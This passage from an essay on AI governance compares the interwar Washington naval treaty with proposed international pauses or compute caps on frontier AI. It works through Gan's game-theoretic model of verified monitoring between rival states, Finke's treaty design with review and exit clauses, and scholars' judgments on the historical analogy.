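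But the overlap between civilian and military AI is narrower at the frontier, because only a few companies train the most capable models. Daley places AI computing between missile silos, which are large, fixed and easy to recognise, and biotechnology, where the same vessel can brew beer or grow germs. A limit on frontier training is therefore more practical than the airliner comparison implies. The public would still miss out on better medicine and software, whereas scrapping battleships deprived civilians of nothing similar.

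### Whether the second power would accept its rank

Japan feared losing a shipbuilding race when it agreed to limit its capital-ship tonnage to 60 per cent of America's in return for a freeze on Pacific bases. It left the treaty once that fear had faded. A joint pause in AI would put China in a similar position, because American models are about seven months ahead of Chinese ones, according to Finke (2026) in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*.

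China might accept a pause more readily than Japan accepted its ratio. As the trailing country, it would lose less from a joint halt, and a seven-month lag sounds less humiliating than a fleet two-fifths smaller. But Chinese leaders may expect to catch up, and a pause would then turn a temporary lag into a lasting one. The nuclear precedent is discouraging. In 1946 the United States proposed the Baruch Plan, which would have given an international body control of all dangerous nuclear work. Boudreaux and colleagues, cited in Hatz (2025), *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, conclude that the Soviet Union rejected the plan as an attempt to preserve American dominance.

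The Washington treaty suggests that a weaker power may accept a fixed disadvantage as long as it fears an arms race more, particularly if it gets something in return. For China, that might be chips or shared access to permitted models. But the two countries would need to renew such a bargain whenever either's expectations changed, and AI could change them much faster than shipbuilding did.

### Gan's model of a pause

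The economist Li Gan's *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) models how long two rivals could keep up a verified pause. In the model, the following country is six months behind and advances partly through its own research and partly by absorbing the leader's ideas. If only the leader stopped, the follower would need twelve months to catch up, because it would have less to copy as the gap narrowed.

Suppose both countries pause for 36 months but their stocks of chips keep growing, with total compute doubling every six months. The visible gap between them stays the same, but a country that starts cheating later has more chips and can reach the frozen frontier sooner. A secret programme would need 12 months to catch up if it began at the start of the pause, 8.6 months if it began a year in, and 5.7 months if it began two years in. The other country has that long to find the programme and restart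 its own. Battleships gave rivals more time, since *Yamato* took four years to build.

Gan then asks whether both countries would still choose to cooperate. In the base example, each values a kept agreement at 2.5, an open race at 1.0 and a successful secret advance at 3.2. If monitoring produces *m* findings a month on average, the chance of catching a secret advance within *w* months is 1 − e^(−mw). A country that is caught gets the race, worth 1.0. Compliance is therefore at least as good as cheating when

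2.5 ≥ 1.0 × (1 − e^(−mw)) + 3.2 × e^(−mw)

This requires *mw* to be at least ln(2.2/1.5), or about 0.383, so a shorter window needs more intense monitoring. Monitoring lowers each country's payoff by 27*m*, and neither will accept a loss greater than the 1.5 it gains by avoiding a race, so *m* can be at most about 0.056. The shortest workable window is therefore 0.383 divided by this maximum, or 6.9 months. The follower's catch-up time falls to that level 18.9 months into the pause.

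| Change to the base example | Last month in which cooperation is supportable |
|---|---|
| None | 18.9 |
| Verified joint safety research | 25.5 |
| Monitoring costs half as much | 31.8 |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | Cannot start |
| Two-month delay in restarting after a finding | 10.9 |
| Compute doubles every three months | 10.9 |
| Leader would win 55 per cent of control in an open race, not 50 | 10.8 |
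| Follower has as much compute as the leader | Cannot start |

In joint safety research, the follower does as much safety work as the leader, and inspectors verify this. Gan assumes that this cuts the chance of catastrophe under cooperation from 10 to 6.8 per cent. This makes the agreement more valuable, so both countries will pay for more monitoring and are less tempted to cheat. Cheaper monitoring directly raises the amount they can afford. The 31.8-month figure is the point at which too little of the planned pause remains for a country that cheats to catch up. The model's range ends there, but cooperation need not break down.

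These numbers are illustrative, and Gan says no evidence guides the values placed on survival and control. The model counts only the money and effort that monitoring takes, not the danger that inspection will expose secrets. Even where the model predicts cooperation, the monitors may catch only 32 per cent of secret advances in time. That makes cheating a poor choice on average, but a government that feared extinction would want a much better chance of catching it.

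The direction of the model's results is more reliable than the dates. American planners could estimate from Japan's 60 per cent ratio roughly how much time and strength they had in reserve. A fixed gap in AI capability would become a less useful guide each month if both countries kept adding chips. Capping their chip stocks as well would slow this decline, which is another argument for something like a fleet ceiling. In the model, rivals closer in capability also have less time to respond, so equal strength might make an AI agreement feel fairer but leave it less stable.

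### Review and exit

The Washington treaty combined a long fixed term with a planned review of new technology. Finke recommends a shorter-term agreement for AI that would cap training compute. A new organisation would work out when it was safe to raise the cap.

| | Washington treaty | Finke's proposal |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed term | To the end of 1936 | Five years |
| Planned review | A conference after eight years on technical change | A new organisation proposes safety conditions during the five years |
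| If the parties agree on nothing new | Limits continue until someone gives notice | Parties extend by two years or end the agreement |
| Exit during the term | None, though a party at war could suspend most obligations | Allowed after extraordinary events |
| Notice | Two years | Four months |

Finke chose four months because the fastest construction of a frontier data centre took about that long. If an outside country suddenly began to catch up, the members would need to be free of the agreement before that country finished building a data centre. If no outsider could catch up, Finke would leave out the exit clause, citing the relative success of the Washington treaty. The treaty supports this, since no party could leave before the end of 1936. But it also let one country end the limits for everyone after that date, and Japan did so at the first opportunity.

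Neither timetable suits a limit on compute alone. If training efficiency rose sixfold each year, a permitted training run at the end of Finke's five years would achieve what would have taken almost 8,000 times as many operations at the start. Finke accepts that a cap on compute would slow AI progress without stopping it. To hold capability steady, the parties would have to review the cap at least yearly.

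Finke warns that if an AI agreement has an expiry date, developers may spend its last years preparing to race. The Japanese navy began designing the *Yamato* class in 1934, two years before the naval limits ended. Limits that continued until the parties agreed to lift them would weaken the incentive to prepare early, but might discourage governments from joining. None of the treaties Finke surveyed included a way for its parties to tell whether its purpose had been achieved. An AI agreement would need one, because governments would accept a temporary halt only if they could see how it might end.

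### Differences that may break the analogy

AI is advancing faster than any interwar weapon did. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* found that the best scores on Epoch's capability index rose almost twice as fast in the latest two years as in the two before. The Washington treaty came into force eighteen months after it was signed. If AI training became six times as efficient each year, it would become about fifteen times as efficient in that time.

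AI companies are also more independent of governments than interwar shipbuilders were. Only governments bought battleships, so they could stop a programme by refusing to pay for it. AI companies get their money from investors and millions of customers, so governments would have to restrain them by law. But some companies have asked for limits. In November 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company would delay pretraining its next frontier model by at least six weeks. Anthropic and OpenAI have both promised to let independent evaluators work inside their companies. These promises may help governments design rules, but a company can withdraw them if its rivals pull ahead.

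Governments have not yet seen what advanced AI might do in a war. The delegates who banned gas in 1925 had seen four years of gas warfare, or knew people who had. Hatz reports a similar pattern after 1945, when the shock of the atomic bomb briefly made governments consider plans for international control that would normally have seemed extreme. The ban on germ warfare is a partial exception to this pattern, but governments gave up very little by agreeing to it. They are much less likely to think they can do without frontier AI.

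The most hopeful difference is that advanced AI might harm the country that builds it, whereas a battleship threatened only its owner's enemies. Germ weapons were more like AI in this respect, because an army could not confine an epidemic to the enemy. If governments came to believe that superintelligence could also harm its builder, each would have a reason to stop developing it even if it did not trust the others.

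In Gan's model, shared danger gives governments a reason to agree to a pause, but it can also make the pause harder to enforce. The pause holds because each country threatens to restart if the other cheats. If an open race carried an 80 per cent chance of catastrophe, the leader would rather keep waiting than carry out that threat, so the follower could cheat without fear. The threat becomes believable only after six months of joint safety research have made a race less deadly, and cooperation can then be sustained until month 10.4. If a race carried a 28 per cent risk, the threat would be believable at once, but avoiding the race would be worth less, and at the base monitoring cost the agreement would last only a few days.

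### How scholars judge the comparison

Scharre and Lamberth concluded in 2022 that a ban on all military AI was probably not feasible, but that governments might be able to restrict particular uses. Their historical cases support that conclusion fairly well, since many of them involve rules about how armies use weapons. The cases are less useful for judging a limit on the general capability of civilian models, which few people were proposing in detail in 2022.

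Hatz reviewed 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. Hatz lists several scholars who consider the two fields too different for a useful comparison, including Kaushik, Klyman and Piliero, Sepasspour and Stewart. They object that AI has uses throughout the economy, is hard to detect, depends heavily on private developers and is changing unpredictably. Hatz replies that even a loose comparison can supply concepts, show which policies would fail and make ambitious proposals easier to discuss. This defence is reasonable, but Hatz included only works that used nuclear history to make recommendations, and people who write such works are likely to think the comparison worthwhile.

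Some of these objections have less force against the interwar cases, because aircraft and chemicals also had uses throughout the economy, private firms made both, and nobody in 1922 knew how either would develop. But the air talks failed, which is a reason to take the objection about civilian uses seriously.

Dasdan (2026) is more pessimistic in *The Tragedy of Productivity*, judging AI harder to control than nuclear, biological and chemical weapons on most of eight dimensions. The ratings are qualitative, and because efforts to control those weapons succeeded, comparing AI only with them makes it look unusually hard to control. Bombers and submarines were also hard to control, and governments failed to restrain either in the Second World War.

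Daley accepts arms control history as a guide to methods, such as how to verify a limit without exposing secrets, but not to strategy. Some nuclear agreements worked partly because both superpowers knew that neither could escape destruction. A country that expected a lead in AI to give it lasting control over its rivals would not have that reason for restraint. Unequal powers can agree on limits without being able to destroy one another, as they did in the Washington treaty. But none of the treaty's members believed that finishing a battleship a few months early would settle the competition permanently, and some American officials now talk about AI in almost those terms.
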